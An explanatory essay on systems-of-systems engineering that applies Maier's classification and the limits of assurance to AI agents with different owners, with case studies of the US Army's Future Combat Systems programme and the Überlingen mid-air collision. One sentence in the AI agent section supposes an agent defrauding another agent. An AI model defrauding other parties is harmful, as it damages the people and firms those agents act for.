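# Systems-of-systems engineering and AI agents with different owners

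## What makes a set of systems a system of systems

A system of systems is made of parts that can work on their own and have separate owners, who run them at least partly for their own purposes. The Internet is the usual example. Each network in it has its own operator and customers, and the networks connect through a protocol, a published set of rules for the messages that independently built systems exchange. Engineers also use the term for a country's air defences, which combine the radars, missile batteries, aircraft and command posts of separate military units, and for road traffic schemes in which public agencies run the signals while private buyers choose the cars. *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an article in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), traces the idea to 1971, when Ackoff wrote about systems of systems whose parts were mostly organisations. Space and defence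 engineers took it up later, and it has since spread to transport, health and energy.

The parts of a system of systems are called its constituent systems, and their independence makes assurance difficult. Assurance means justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in stated conditions. For an aircraft or a lift, assurance comes from an integrator, one body with the authority to specify the whole, combine the parts, test the result and accept it. A system of systems may have no integrator. AI agents from different companies have begun to interact in much the same way, with an owner for each agent but none for the exchange between them. The older engineering literature therefore applies directly to them.

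### Two criteria

For a definition, engineers most often cite *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (1998) by Mark Maier of the Aerospace Corporation. Maier begins by objecting that the term, taken literally, is too broad. A system is a collection of components that together do something no single component does. The disk drive, monitor and processor of a personal computer are themselves systems, so a personal computer is formally a system of systems, and the term doesn't distinguish one kind of system from another. He argues that a separate class is worth having only if its members make different demands on the people who design, develop or run them.

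He found that difference in two properties. Operational independence means that each part still does something useful when someone takes the whole apart. Managerial independence means that the parts do operate on their own, and that separate owners acquire, run and change them for purposes other than those of the whole. A system of systems must have both. A missile is not one, because its motor, body and sensor serve no customer separately. An air defence network is one if its radars, batteries and command centres can and do operate alone, with no single body in charge of buying or commanding them. The same network would not qualify if one authority bought everything and removed each redundancy that let an element work by itself.

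Earlier writers had classified systems by size, by the complexity of the components, or by the distance between them. Maier rejected distance and complexity as tests, using air defence systems as an example. If an air defence system has one strong acquisition authority and one operational command, engineers should structure and manage it the same way whether it sits on a single ship or covers hundreds of square miles. Scale also makes no difference if the system consists of independently developed systems under partly independent command. Distance does limit the interfaces, since parts that sit together can share power and materials as well as information, and can exchange information faster. Complexity matters for estimates of cost and reliability, but neither it nor distance determines who makes decisions about the system.

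A system of systems always costs more than a system designed only for the joint purpose, because parts that can operate alone duplicate one another's capabilities. Maier gave several reasons why people end up with one anyway. It may arise partly by accident, or the separate usefulness of the parts may be worth the extra money. Sometimes no single customer pays the whole bill, so nobody is in a position to minimise it.

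### How two criteria became five characteristics

Textbooks commonly credit Maier with five characteristics. An early and likely source is Sage and Cuppan (2001), in *On the Systems Engineering and Management of Systems of Systems*, who cite the 1998 article for a list made up of operational independence, managerial independence and three more:

- geographic distribution: the parts are far apart and exchange mainly information, with little material or energy passing between them;
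- emergent behaviour: behaviour of the whole that arises from interaction and that no part shows alone;
- evolutionary development: the whole is never finished, because people add, change and remove parts and functions as they gain experience with it.

The 1998 article mentions that such systems are commonly distributed and evolutionary, but only as an observation. The five-item list may well be Maier's own. *Agent Based Modeling the Emergent Behavior of a System of Systems* attributes the same five items to his 1996 conference paper, an earlier version of the article. If this is right, he later cut the list to two items, while much of the literature kept all five.

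Sage and Cuppan also added a rule that a system qualifies when all or a majority of the five characteristics are present. This rule admits systems that Maier's test excludes. Suppose a bank owns data centres on three continents, changes its software every week, and sees traffic patterns across them that no single machine produces. The bank's system has three of the five characteristics, so it qualifies under the majority rule, but by Maier's test it is an ordinary system because one owner can order any change. Maier's test is better for questions of assurance, because the bank can freeze its software, test the whole system and accept it, while the owners of a true system of systems may be unable to do so. Reference works differ on whether the five characteristics are criteria. SEBoK calls them "characteristics (not criteria)" and treats the two kinds of independence as decisive, while the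 annotation in SEBoK's *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* describes them as "characteristics of, or criteria for" the class.

Emergent behaviour includes both wanted effects, which Sage and Cuppan consider the main reason to build a system of systems, and unwanted ones. The unwanted effects become serious when, for example, functions of several constituent systems interact in a way that threatens safety, and nobody has the time or resources to test every path through all of them beforehand.

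### Types by strength of central authority

Maier divided systems of systems into three types by the form of managerial control, though he considered the evidence for this division much less clear than the evidence for the two criteria. In a directed system of systems, a central management builds and runs the whole for specific purposes. The constituent systems could operate alone but normally follow central direction, as in most air defence networks. In a collaborative system of systems, the members agree on purposes, but the central organisation cannot compel them. He put the Internet in this type because its standards body cannot enforce its standards, and the only real sanction is the large operators' refusal to carry traffic. A virtual system of systems has neither a central authority nor an agreed purpose. Large-scale and possibly desirable order may emerge, but it depends on mechanisms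 that are hard to see. His examples were the World Wide Web and national economies.

US defence engineers added a fourth type, which falls between directed and collaborative. An acknowledged system of systems has recognised objectives, a designated manager and its own resources, but the constituent systems keep their own owners, budgets and development plans, so the manager can change them only by agreement. SEBoK cites three sources for the four types, which are Maier's article, a 2008 conference paper by Dahmann and Baldwin on the state of US defence systems of systems, and a later international standard. Maier's article does not include the acknowledged type, so among these sources the term originates in the 2008 paper. Systems of systems are now usually classified by these four types, though most real cases mix them and drift from one to another. The Internet, for example, began as a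 directed system under a US defence research agency.

In *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, the software engineer Ian Sommerville criticises the names of the types. He objects that "directed" suggests an authority that no real organisation has, since management always involves negotiation, and that every system of systems needs collaboration, whatever its type. He would classify them by governance, meaning the decision processes that set goals, policies and constraints. One organisation may govern everything, a voluntary body on which all the owners sit may make binding decisions, or there may be no formal mechanism, only managers who, for instance, give one another several months' notice before they change an interface. He goes too far in denying directive authority altogether, because a company can switch off its own server. But in a particular case, it is easier to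 determine who may make a binding decision than how collaborative the system is.

### Designing for parts that may leave

The designer of a system of systems does not fully control how the parts are developed or how their owners operate them. Maier drew four design principles from this by refining older rules of thumb to suit systems of systems.

The rule of stable intermediate forms comes from building construction, where a structure should hold itself up at many stages before it is complete. Members of a system of systems may join late or withdraw, so every partial assembly should work technically, be economically worthwhile for each participant, and keep enough political support to continue. Air defence planners, for example, include fallback modes that go down to a single gunner with binoculars. It should therefore be possible to remove a component without destroying the behaviour that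 the other participants want from the whole.

He uses the term "policy triage" for choosing what to control. A central team that tries to control too much will fail for lack of authority, and if it controls too little, the parts no longer form a system. His best example is the video standard of the Moving Picture Experts Group (MPEG). The group fixed the format of the compressed stream and the steps for decompressing it, so that any player could read any recording, but deliberately left the compression method open. Firms could still compete over compression, which removed one reason not to adopt the standard.

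A central team also has leverage at the interfaces. Where the parts are highly independent, "the architecture of the system-of-systems is the interfaces", and the team can design nothing else. For example, it cannot minimise the lifetime cost of the whole, because the owners make the decisions that determine that cost. But it can choose interface standards that give as many participants as possible a reason to invest.

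The last principle is to design in cooperation, so that each participant judges itself better off inside the system than outside. Designers can do this by making the system easy to join and its benefits large, or by making each member's welfare depend partly on that of the others. They can also make non-compliance burdensome, though Maier noted that they use this method less.

He then considered what happens when builders treat a system of systems as a single system. They believe that they have control where they have none, and to save money they remove the redundancy and intermediate forms that would have kept the whole working through a partner's delay or withdrawal. His example was the International Space Station, still in development when he wrote. National space agencies built its components largely independently, yet the components depended closely on one another in operation. One Russian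 component had to keep the assembly in orbit, and none of the others could fly without it. NASA, the integrating organisation, had considerable authority over specifications but little influence over whether that component would arrive on schedule, or at all. The design would have suited a single owner, but to be consistent with having several it needed duplicate propulsion and life support, so that smaller versions of the station could operate. This would clearly have cost more.

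Mistaking one type of system of systems for another has similar effects. The designer of a directed system can, within limits, require an element to act against its own interests. This is unlikely to work in a collaborative system, and military commanders who assume that other services will cooperate may find that they don't. People who mistake a virtual system for a collaborative one can expect it to develop purposes that nobody chose, as the Web did after starting as a way to exchange scientific data.

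Maier supports this with a few cases that he selected himself. He admitted that formal experiments are not really possible, since nobody builds the same complex system twice by different methods to compare the results. The station was eventually built, which suggests that misclassification leads to dependence and trouble more often than to outright failure. His argument about control does not depend on many cases, however, because an owner who cannot order a change should not write a plan that relies on ordering one.

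### What an assurance argument takes for granted

Ordinary assurance depends on four things that engineers seldom list because they take them for granted. Suppose a manufacturer claims that an infusion pump will not deliver more than a set dose. The claim has a clear boundary, covering the pump, its software and perhaps its power supply, so a reader can tell what lies outside it. A specification determines whether a test result counts as a pass or a failure. The evidence applies to a validated configuration, which is the exact set of component versions and settings that were tested. Someone is answerable for the claim, with the power to order a repair and the duty to respond if the claim proves false.

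The boundary of a system of systems can be unclear. Except in the directed type, according to SEBoK's *Architecting Approaches for Systems of Systems*, the system may not be clearly defined, and its architects may have only partial knowledge of the constituent systems. Sage and Cuppan give the example of the NATO-led operation in Bosnia in the 1990s, for which planners expected to connect national communication systems that had not been engineered as one. They quote Wentz's description of the job as "integrating what you get, not necessarily what you need".

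A system of systems lacks a complete specification for a different reason. Each constituent system already has requirements from its own users, and these may conflict with what the whole needs. Abbott (2006), in *Open at the Top; Open at the Bottom*, goes further and argues that a system of systems has no fixed top-level function. People keep inventing uses for it, so he considers it wishful thinking to expect a specification perfect enough to last. His main example is the US postal service, on which others built mail-order shopping, stamp collecting and chain letters. One government agency owns that service, so it is an ordinary system by Maier's criteria, and the example shows that new uses can prevent a lasting specification even when a system has a single owner. Abbott also holds that change in a system of systems is mostly slow enough for people to adapt, which may not be true of software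 whose suppliers revise it every few months.

A system of systems has no fixed configuration because the owners update their systems on separate schedules, to suit each system's original users. SEBoK describes full end-to-end testing after every change as prohibitively costly in many large cases, and sometimes nobody has the money or the authority to test the whole even once. Engineers then rely on simulation and data from actual operation, so some of the evidence arrives after the public is already relying on the system. Even engineers who know each part well may not predict the effects of a change, since it can interact with dependencies in other systems.

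How much is missing depends on the type. Applied to the four definitions, the presuppositions come out roughly as follows.

| Type | Boundary | Specification | Fixed configuration | Someone answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | The central manager draws it | Covers the whole | The manager can order a freeze | The central manager |
| Acknowledged | The designated manager draws it | Objectives for the whole; owners keep their own requirements | Only while the owners agree | The manager for the objectives, each owner for its part |
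| Collaborative | Shifts as members join and leave | Agreed purposes and interfaces | None for the whole | Each owner for its part |
| Virtual | None that all accept | None beyond any published standards | None | Each owner, if anyone can find out who that is |

### Three arrangements of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model with surrounding software that plans, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. This definition follows *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. A program that books a flight, notices that the payment failed and tries another card is an agent. A program that sends one prompt to a model and prints the reply is not, because it lacks this loop. The report sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two agents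 share, and these tiers match three everyday arrangements.

An insurer may run a set of agents that process claims: one extracts facts from documents, another checks them against the policy, and a third drafts the decision. This is a single system by Maier's criteria, regardless of the number of agents or the location of the servers, because one organisation specifies, runs and can stop all of them. All four presuppositions of assurance can be met. Testing the system is still hard because, as Reid and colleagues stress, failures of interacting agents do not break down into failures of individual ones. The classification is less clear when employees in different departments use their own agents and those agents affect one another through a shared calendar or codebase. This looks more like a directed system of systems that management has not recognised as one.

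A manufacturer's purchasing agent may negotiate with a supplier's sales agent under a contract between the two firms. Each firm runs its agent for its own profit and cannot command the other's, so the arrangement is collaborative. The contract can set message formats, spending limits, record-keeping and notice of changes, which gives the arrangement a boundary and part of a specification. Each firm answers for its own agent. The contract alone does not let either firm see how the other's agent works or stop the other from updating it. If both firms trade through a marketplace whose operator has objectives, staff and a rulebook, the arrangement is closer to the acknowledged type.

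A sales agent that only negotiates lacks operational independence because it has no use outside the exchange, just as a missile's motor has no use outside the missile. The supplier's whole sales operation, including its stock records, approval rules and staff, does meet the criterion, since the staff could take the order by telephone. Treating that operation as the constituent system preserves the classification but makes assurance harder, because the behaviour that matters to the buyer then depends on records and rules behind the agent. Many agents are also too short-lived to meet Maier's requirement of a continuing operational existence. A firm may start an agent for one negotiation and delete it afterwards, but the firm's deployment lasts, which is another reason to treat the whole operation as the constituent system.

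The last case is agents that belong to strangers and meet on the open internet. They are closest to a virtual system of systems because they have no central authority or common purpose. They form an agent ecosystem, the general term for agents with different owners that can affect one another, together with the channels and services they share. Reid and colleagues describe distrust as the default between such agents, with a common minimum of rules only where participants adopt one voluntarily. It is doubtful that every agent ecosystem counts as a system. The international standard that SEBoK quotes requires the members to provide a capability that none could achieve alone, and two agents that merely collide, or one that defrauds another, provide no such capability. Abbott's description of a system of systems as an environment in which other systems operate fits these cases better. Agents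 with different owners may also be less independent than they seem, since they can run on the same underlying model.

These arrangements are not equally common. In consultations with a selection of firms in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely connected agents to one another by design, and that agents facing the public mostly had narrow tasks under strict limits. But agents that consumers run for themselves had begun to use companies' customer services. A company contacted this way did not choose the agent, has no agreement about how it should behave, and may not know that it is dealing with one. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable person or organisation to answer for every agent. Each part of the system would then have a responsible owner, and the company could at least find out whom to contact.

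## Future Combat Systems: a lead integrator without control of all the parts

From 2003 to 2009 the US Army tried to replace most of its combat equipment with one family of new systems through a programme called Future Combat Systems (FCS). The family included crewed armoured vehicles, robotic ground vehicles, drones, a cannon and a missile launcher for targets out of sight, and sensors that soldiers would leave behind to watch an area, all joined by one information network. The Army wanted the new force to be as deadly and as hard to destroy as the existing one but much lighter, on the theory that crews who knew where the enemy was would need less armour. It planned to equip 15 brigades, about a third of the active force.

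The Army called FCS a system of systems and gave the programme an integrator. The case is well documented because Congress required its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to report on FCS every year. Many of these reports share the main title *Defense Acquisitions*, so readers need the dates to tell them apart.

### Why the Army hired an integrator

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) traced the Army's decision to use a lead integrator to weaknesses the Army saw in itself. Its infantry, armour, artillery and aviation branches had always written their own requirements and developed their own weapons, and the Army had then tried, with little success, to make the results work together. It had experts on tanks but too few on software and networks, and software would control an estimated 95 per cent of FCS's performance. It also lacked the people to run a separate programme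 for each vehicle and weapon, which would have required several fully staffed offices. The Defense Department's civilian workforce had shrunk by 38 per cent between 1989 and 2002. Yet the Army wanted to finish development in about five and a half years, less time than a single weapon system usually takes.

In May 2003 it therefore hired Boeing as lead system integrator, a contractor that does much of the work of defining and managing a programme that the government would normally do itself. Boeing brought in Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) as a subcontractor to share the role. The Army also had a commercial motive, because its leaders believed that defence contractors earned most of their profit in production and so had less reason to care about development. They thought an integrator that could earn well from development, and might not stay on for production, would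 have a reason to do its best work early. Kenneth Krieg, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, described the strategy to reporters as "experimental", according to Government Executive's *Officials describe risks in Army transformation program* (2007).

### What the role covered

Unlike an ordinary prime contractor, which builds to its customer's specification, Boeing helped write the specification. The Army set the operational requirements, meaning what a brigade had to be able to do. Boeing and the Army then worked out what each system had to achieve, and sometimes revised the operational requirements as they went. Boeing signed the contracts with the firms that would build the vehicles and other main systems, so the Army had no direct contract with them.

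The joint teams that managed the work had far more integrator staff than Army representatives. An official on the integrator's side told GAO that the network team had 28 integrator staff for every Army representative. Even for the crewed vehicles, which the Army knew more about, the ratio was about 15 to 1, and some of the people on the Army's side were hired contractors.

The Army kept more power over the choice of subcontractors. It made Boeing hold a competition to choose the firms directly below it, and the Army could veto the winners. It also told Boeing to appoint further integrators lower down, which ran their own competitions. Army officials took part as far down as the fourth tier, where they helped choose the firm that would build a defence against rocket-propelled grenades.

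Boeing and the Army also jointly led the organisation that tested the prototypes. The Army's test command normally conducts or monitors development tests so that it can give an independent judgement. On FCS it had to rely on Boeing, which had helped to define the solution, to plan and carry out enough tests. Members of the Army's test community doubted that they could stay independent.

By Maier's test, the core of FCS hardly qualified even as a directed system of systems, because a single customer was buying every part and had designed the parts to depend on a shared network. It resembled one in having one customer, one integrator and one architecture. Outside the core, FCS had to work with as many as 170 independent complementary systems and associated programmes, partly through about 100 network interfaces, and its schedule had to match theirs. Boeing did not run these programmes, and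 the Army remained responsible for completing them.

### How the programme failed

The Army started development before it knew whether the technology would work. Defense Department policy required every critical technology to be mature at that point, but *Defense Acquisitions* (Francis, 2009), a GAO director's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, reports that only 40 per cent were close. The Office of the Secretary of Defense approved the start anyway and scheduled a follow-up review, which never took place. The Army expected to mature the remaining technologies in three years. It also used a fairly lenient measure, which counted a technology as ready once engineers had tested a model or prototype in a relevant environment, even if its final form still needed work. GAO's standard required a prototype that worked in realistic conditions.

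Another GAO report titled *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), published in March, repeats the auditors' earlier finding that Future Combat Systems also lacked firm requirements, a realistic cost estimate and sufficient funding, all of which they considered necessary to justify a programme.

The Army set a weight limit for the crewed vehicles without knowing what the technology could deliver. The limit was originally 24 tons, so that a C-130 transport aircraft could carry them. (Francis put the starting weight at 19 tons.) At 24 tons the vehicles couldn't carry enough armour to survive, partly because a new armour the Army was developing protected less than expected for its weight. The Army raised the limit to 29 tons, which meant that the vehicles would need a larger aircraft, the C-17, although much of the case for a light force had rested on easy transport. GAO warned that further changes of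 this kind could keep development going while the Army got less for its money.

The network was harder to adjust because everything else depended on it. Every FCS system had to run through a common layer of software, which Boeing was writing and GAO compared to Microsoft Windows. The vehicles also needed the network for protection, since information was supposed to make up for their thinner armour. The network in turn relied mainly on two programmes outside FCS: the Joint Tactical Radio System, which was developing new radios, and the Warfighter Information Network-Tactical, which was developing the Army's battlefield communications. Both were immature and fell behind, which delayed FCS too, as Francis testified. The vehicles were therefore being designed for a network that did not yet exist, while other managers were still developing its radios.

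The software estimate also grew, from the roughly 33 million lines of code the Army first expected to 63 million by 2007 and more than 114 million by 2009. Francis credited the Army with disciplined management of the software work but said late and changing requirements had impaired it.

The Army restructured the programme more than once. It stretched development from five and a half years to ten. In early 2007 it dropped or deferred four of the planned systems, which left 14, and lowered the number of sets that it would buy each year. The cost kept rising even so. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2010) included a comparison of the 2003 estimates with those of 2009, with costs in fiscal year 2009 dollars:

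| | 2003 estimate | 2009 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $89.8 billion | $159.3 billion |
| Research and development | $20.9 billion | $29.0 billion |
| Procurement | $68.2 billion | $129.3 billion |
| Start of development to first operational capability | 7 years 6 months | 12 years 3 months |
| Lines of software code | 34 million | More than 114 million |
| Critical technologies expected to be mature | 2006 | 2009 |

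The program's total estimated cost had risen by about 77 per cent. Independent estimates were higher than the Army's, but the Office of the Secretary of Defense let the Army use its own figures in its budget requests.

By 2009 the Army had spent about 60 per cent of its planned development money and time but had only reached preliminary design. The expensive work of detailed design and testing still lay ahead, and the plan required Congress to start funding production before anyone had shown that the network worked. Congress had ordered a review for that year to decide whether FCS should continue, change or end. In April, before the review, Defense Secretary Robert Gates proposed cancelling the vehicles, arguing that their designs ignored the lessons of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan and that the contract's fees gave the government little leverage over cost. The Defense Department cancelled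 the whole programme in June and told the Army to move away from lead system integrators. FCS had cost an estimated $18 billion over six years.

### Conflicting interests, untested technology or divided command

Three explanations fit these events, and each points to a different remedy.

Boeing had a conflict of interest because it advised the Army on what to build and also earned money from building it. The development contract, worth $17.5 billion in its 2006 form, allowed fees of up to 15 per cent, or about $2.3 billion. Boeing could earn more than 80 per cent of the fee by the critical design review planned for 2011, before the Army had seen prototypes of the whole system working together. GAO had found that most cost growth in weapons programmes comes after that review. The contract required only Boeing's best efforts, so if FCS fell short, Boeing would still recover its costs and might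 earn the full fee.

Boeing also supplied critical parts. The Army let it develop the common software layer without a competition. As integrator, Boeing ran the competition for the screens and controls that soldiers would use, and a separate Boeing unit won the contract. The 2006 contract barred Boeing and SAIC from competing for any more subcontracts, but by then Boeing already had both pieces of software. In 2007 the Army decided to make Boeing the prime contractor for early production, which undid the Army's original plan to keep the integrator focused on development.

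These conflicts were real, but there is weaker evidence that they caused the failure. GAO described them mostly as risks to oversight, and they do not explain the disappointing armour or the late radios. The Army's position was also compromised. In 2004 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, pointed out that Army staff were acting as both Boeing's teammates and its customer. FCS made up most of the Army's investment budget, and senior officers had little reason to report that it was failing.

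Untested technology explains more of the programme's difficulties. The Army itself chose the 2003 starting date and the five-and-a-half-year schedule, so any contractor would have inherited both. Francis testified that the main obstacle was that the programme could not be carried out within reasonable limits of engineering, time and money, and that the difficulties were apparent from the outset. GAO judges all weapons programmes by the rule that knowledge should come before commitment, so its auditors were likely to look for this kind of fault, but the programme missed its maturity dates regardless of that rule.

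The argument that divided command explains the failure of FCS rests on the outside programmes. Neither Boeing nor the FCS managers could order the radio programme to finish on time or change its priorities to suit the vehicles. The Secretary of Defense did have authority over all the parts, since he was above both the Army and the radio programme, and he ended FCS within a few months. But for most of the programme's life his office used that authority very little and largely accepted the Army's plans. It began active oversight only in about the last two years. FCS lacked a body that could both command all the parts and follow them closely enough to use that power in time.

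Divided command also worsened the effects of immature technology. One manager in charge of both the vehicles and the radios could not have made the radios work sooner, but could have held back the vehicle designs until the radios were ready, or designed the vehicles to fight without them. The network was late because the technology was immature, but divided command helps explain why so much other work went ahead as though the network would be on time.

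### What worked, and what Congress changed

The Army's influence over subcontractors was among the best features of the programme. In earlier programmes a prime contractor brought its own suppliers, and the Army had little say. On FCS the Army could see who was competing several tiers down, and it could insist on common parts, so that every crewed vehicle would use the same engines and sensors. Francis thought this visibility had benefited the programme and that future ones should consider it. But the Army also became partly responsible for the performance of firms it had helped to choose.

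He also praised the decision to design the network deliberately instead of assembling it from whatever the separate weapons already contained, as had been done before. By 2009 the Army understood much better what such a network needed to do and how to demonstrate it. In 2006 the Army had set up a task force of soldiers to try out early FCS equipment, and they found faults and suggested design changes. These successes came from giving someone a view of the whole, which the old branches had never had.

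Oversight from outside the Army got harder, though. Several of the systems inside FCS were large enough to have been major programmes on their own, and as separate programmes each would have had to report to Congress. Because the Army combined them, Congress got less detail about each system.

Congress restricted the integrator role while FCS was still running. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2007 barred lead system integrators on major systems from having a direct financial interest in developing or building any individual part. It allowed exceptions, such as when a firm had won the work in a competition and the Defense Department had taken steps against conflicts of interest. Under the following year's act, from October 2010 the department could not give the role on a major system to any company that wasn't already performing it on that system. That act also restricted new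 integrator contracts once a system had passed its first, small-scale stage of production.

These limits address conflicts of interest. They also push the government to rebuild its own staff, since it can no longer hire a company to make up for the staff shortage that led the Army to hire Boeing. They do not help when a radio programme under another manager runs late, and a government integrator can be just as optimistic as a company about untested technology.

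### How far the lesson reaches

FCS had an integrator but lacked four things that an assurance argument depends on. Its boundary was unclear in practice, because the network needed equipment from outside programmes. Its specification was incomplete, and in 2009 the requirements for individual systems still did not match the emerging designs. Testers had no fixed configuration for the first equipment meant for existing brigades, because they were testing stand-ins that differed from what the Army would field. Nobody was fully answerable for the result, because Boeing owed only its best efforts and the Army had shared in the main decisions. Appointing an integrator does not create any of these, and Boeing could have supplied them only for parts that it controlled and that already existed.

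Central authority is therefore no substitute for control of the parts, and proposals to put one operator in charge of an ecosystem of AI agents raise the same question. But FCS is a single case, chosen for study because it went badly, so it doesn't show that integrators always fail. Its schedule and technology might have made it fail under any form of management. Integrators with incomplete control have also succeeded with some difficulty, as NASA did with the space station although it could not command its Russian partner. A fair test would compare programmes of similar difficulty with and without a lead integrator, which the FCS reports don't do.

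The Army's actions after the cancellation are some evidence against blaming the integrator alone. The Army planned to deliver new equipment every two years in packages that each included part of the network, so that each would be useful before the rest arrived. This is close to Maier's rule of stable intermediate forms. Francis suggested a similar change for the new vehicles, so that they could benefit from a network without depending on it. Yet in December 2009, six months after telling the Army to give up the integrator approach, the Defense Department approved small-scale production of the first FCS radios and sensors, while acknowledging that they were immature and unreliable and did not perform as required. Boeing had managed their development, but the government decided to buy them. GAO recommended that the Army fix the faults before fielding the equipment or buying more, and the department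 agreed.

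## Air traffic control: many operators under a common rule-maker

Civil aviation has no integrator, unlike Future Combat Systems, which had one that did not control all the parts. Airlines run the aircraft, competing manufacturers build them, and each state decides who controls the traffic in its airspace. Their common rule-maker is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Member states write ICAO's standards into their own laws but can depart from a standard and publish the difference. ICAO cannot order an airline to retrain a pilot or a control centre to put a second controller on duty. In Maier's terms, civil aviation is therefore a collaborative system of systems, although each state can compel the companies under its own law.

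### How the onboard system pairs two aircraft

Controllers keep aircraft apart by radar and radio. As a backup, airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which needs no equipment on the ground. The United States has required it since 1993, and Europe and the Middle East since 2000. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, explains how TCAS works in its account of a collision near Überlingen.

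TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes, and finds its direction with a directional antenna. Every second it projects the flight paths forward to the point where the two aircraft will be closest. At cruising altitude, if they will pass too close, the crew hears "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before that point. Pilots should then look for the other aircraft and be ready to act, but should not manoeuvre because of this warning. At about 35 seconds TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend.

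The devices on the two aircraft coordinate these advisories, so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. Where possible, they choose directions that keep the flight paths from crossing, so the lower aircraft descends. A pilot has to switch off the autopilot and start the manoeuvre within five seconds, because TCAS does not fly the aircraft. The plan works only if neither crew manoeuvres against its advisory.

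### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were converging at right angles over southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. The control centre in Zurich was responsible for that airspace. One controller was handling all of its traffic from two adjacent workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled the visual alarm that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision, and he did not know it was off.

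The controller was busy with a late flight into a nearby airport and noticed the conflict only 43 seconds before the collision. He told the Tupolev to descend quickly. Just as he finished speaking, TCAS issued a "climb" advisory to the Tupolev and a "descend" advisory to the Boeing. The Boeing's captain began to descend within about two seconds. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb, and the instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down." The controller then repeated his instruction and gave the wrong position for the other aircraft. The Tupolev kept descending, and the two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

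The BFU concluded that the controller's late instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. It also assumed that the Tupolev crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. This second judgement is less certain, because nobody can know what the crew would have done. Together, the two judgements make the accident an unusually clear case of harmful emergent behaviour, since either safeguard would probably have worked alone but the combination put both aircraft into a descent.

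TCAS could not correct the mistake. The version on both aircraft could reverse its advisories, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Its designers had set such conditions so that crews would not lose trust in a device that kept changing its instructions. The two aircraft were descending at almost the same rate, so they stayed within 100 feet of each other. Instead of reversing its advisories, TCAS told the Boeing to descend faster, which reduced the gap further.

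### Rules that left the choice open

Neither crew had a single clear rule for what to do when the controller and TCAS gave conflicting instructions. The BFU compared the documents in force on the day of the accident and found them incomplete and partly contradictory.

| Document | Content | BFU's criticism |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO Annex 2, rules of the air | Pilots remain responsible for the action that best avoids a collision, including manoeuvres based on TCAS | Leaves unclear what a pilot must do after an advisory |
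| ICAO Annex 10, equipment standards | Pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to an advisory | Clear, but in a volume of mainly technical specifications |
| ICAO procedures for aircraft operations | TCAS assists pilots, who keep "full authority" over how to resolve a conflict | Gives pilots a choice that the design of TCAS cannot allow |
| ICAO letter to states on training, 1997 | Pilots respond in the advised direction within five seconds | Much clearer, but partly contradicts the other ICAO documents |
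| Manufacturer's guide for pilots | TCAS is a "backup" to air traffic control, yet pilots must follow an advisory that conflicts with a clearance | Readers could take "backup" to mean that the controller has priority |
| Tupolev flight manual | Ranks correct execution of controllers' instructions among the most important safeguards, and prohibits manoeuvres opposite to an advisory | Gives the controller the highest priority |

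A leaflet from Europe's joint aviation authorities contained the right answer, which was to follow the advisory when the two conflicted, but it had no legal force in this case because neither airline came from a member state.

Russia had also published a difference from ICAO's rules on right of way. Under the Russian rule, a pilot who saw another aircraft on his left at the same altitude should descend, and a pilot who saw one on his right should climb. At Überlingen the rule would have sent the Tupolev down and the Boeing up, the reverse of the TCAS advisories. German rules applied in that airspace. BFU judged that right of way had no practical effect on the collision, since neither crew could judge the other's path by eye at night.

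The Tupolev crew's manual prohibited their manoeuvre, which BFU listed among the immediate causes. But the same manual gave the controller priority, and the crew had already begun to obey him when the advisory came. They had also never practised with TCAS in a simulator, and according to the airline, none of its pilots involved had experienced a real TCAS event. The confused rules make the crew's decision much easier to understand, but do not fully explain it.

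### The earlier near miss in Japan

The same conflict had occurred 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001 a controller ordered a climbing Japan Airlines Boeing 747 to descend. TCAS then advised its crew to climb, but the captain kept descending, while the crew of a Japan Airlines DC-10 followed their own advisory to descend. The aircraft passed within tens of metres of each other near Yaizu. The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) reported 100 people injured, all aboard the 747.

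Both aircraft belonged to one airline, so the danger could arise without crews from different countries using different manuals. It was enough that a controller and an onboard device could give opposite instructions and that a crew could choose which to follow. Well before Überlingen, the trade press, including FlightGlobal (2001), had described how one crew ignored TCAS and the other obeyed it. But Fullbrook (2002) reported that Japanese investigators were calling for international rules giving TCAS precedence over controllers only after that collision.

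### A priority rule at the interface

In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory even if a controller gave a contrary instruction before, during or after it. The only exception was when following the advisory would be too dangerous. In 2004 the BFU added that pilots should never manoeuvre opposite to an advisory. ICAO has since given TCAS advisories priority over controllers' instructions, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, an analysis on a pilot's website.

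Neither system had the information needed to settle the matter alone. TCAS cannot detect what a controller says over the radio. The automatic link that could have sent its advisories to the ground was not in use, so the controller could learn of one only from a pilot's spoken report. ICAO's procedures prohibited controllers from interfering with a manoeuvre once a pilot had reported it. The Boeing's crew did not report theirs until 23 seconds after the advisory, partly because the frequency was busy, and by then the controller was talking to another aircraft and did not hear them.

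ICAO had also deliberately kept the systems separate by requiring controllers to treat aircraft with TCAS exactly like those without it. This independence makes sense because a last defence that relied on the controller could fail when he did. But it meant that only the crew received both instructions, and they had a few seconds to choose between them.

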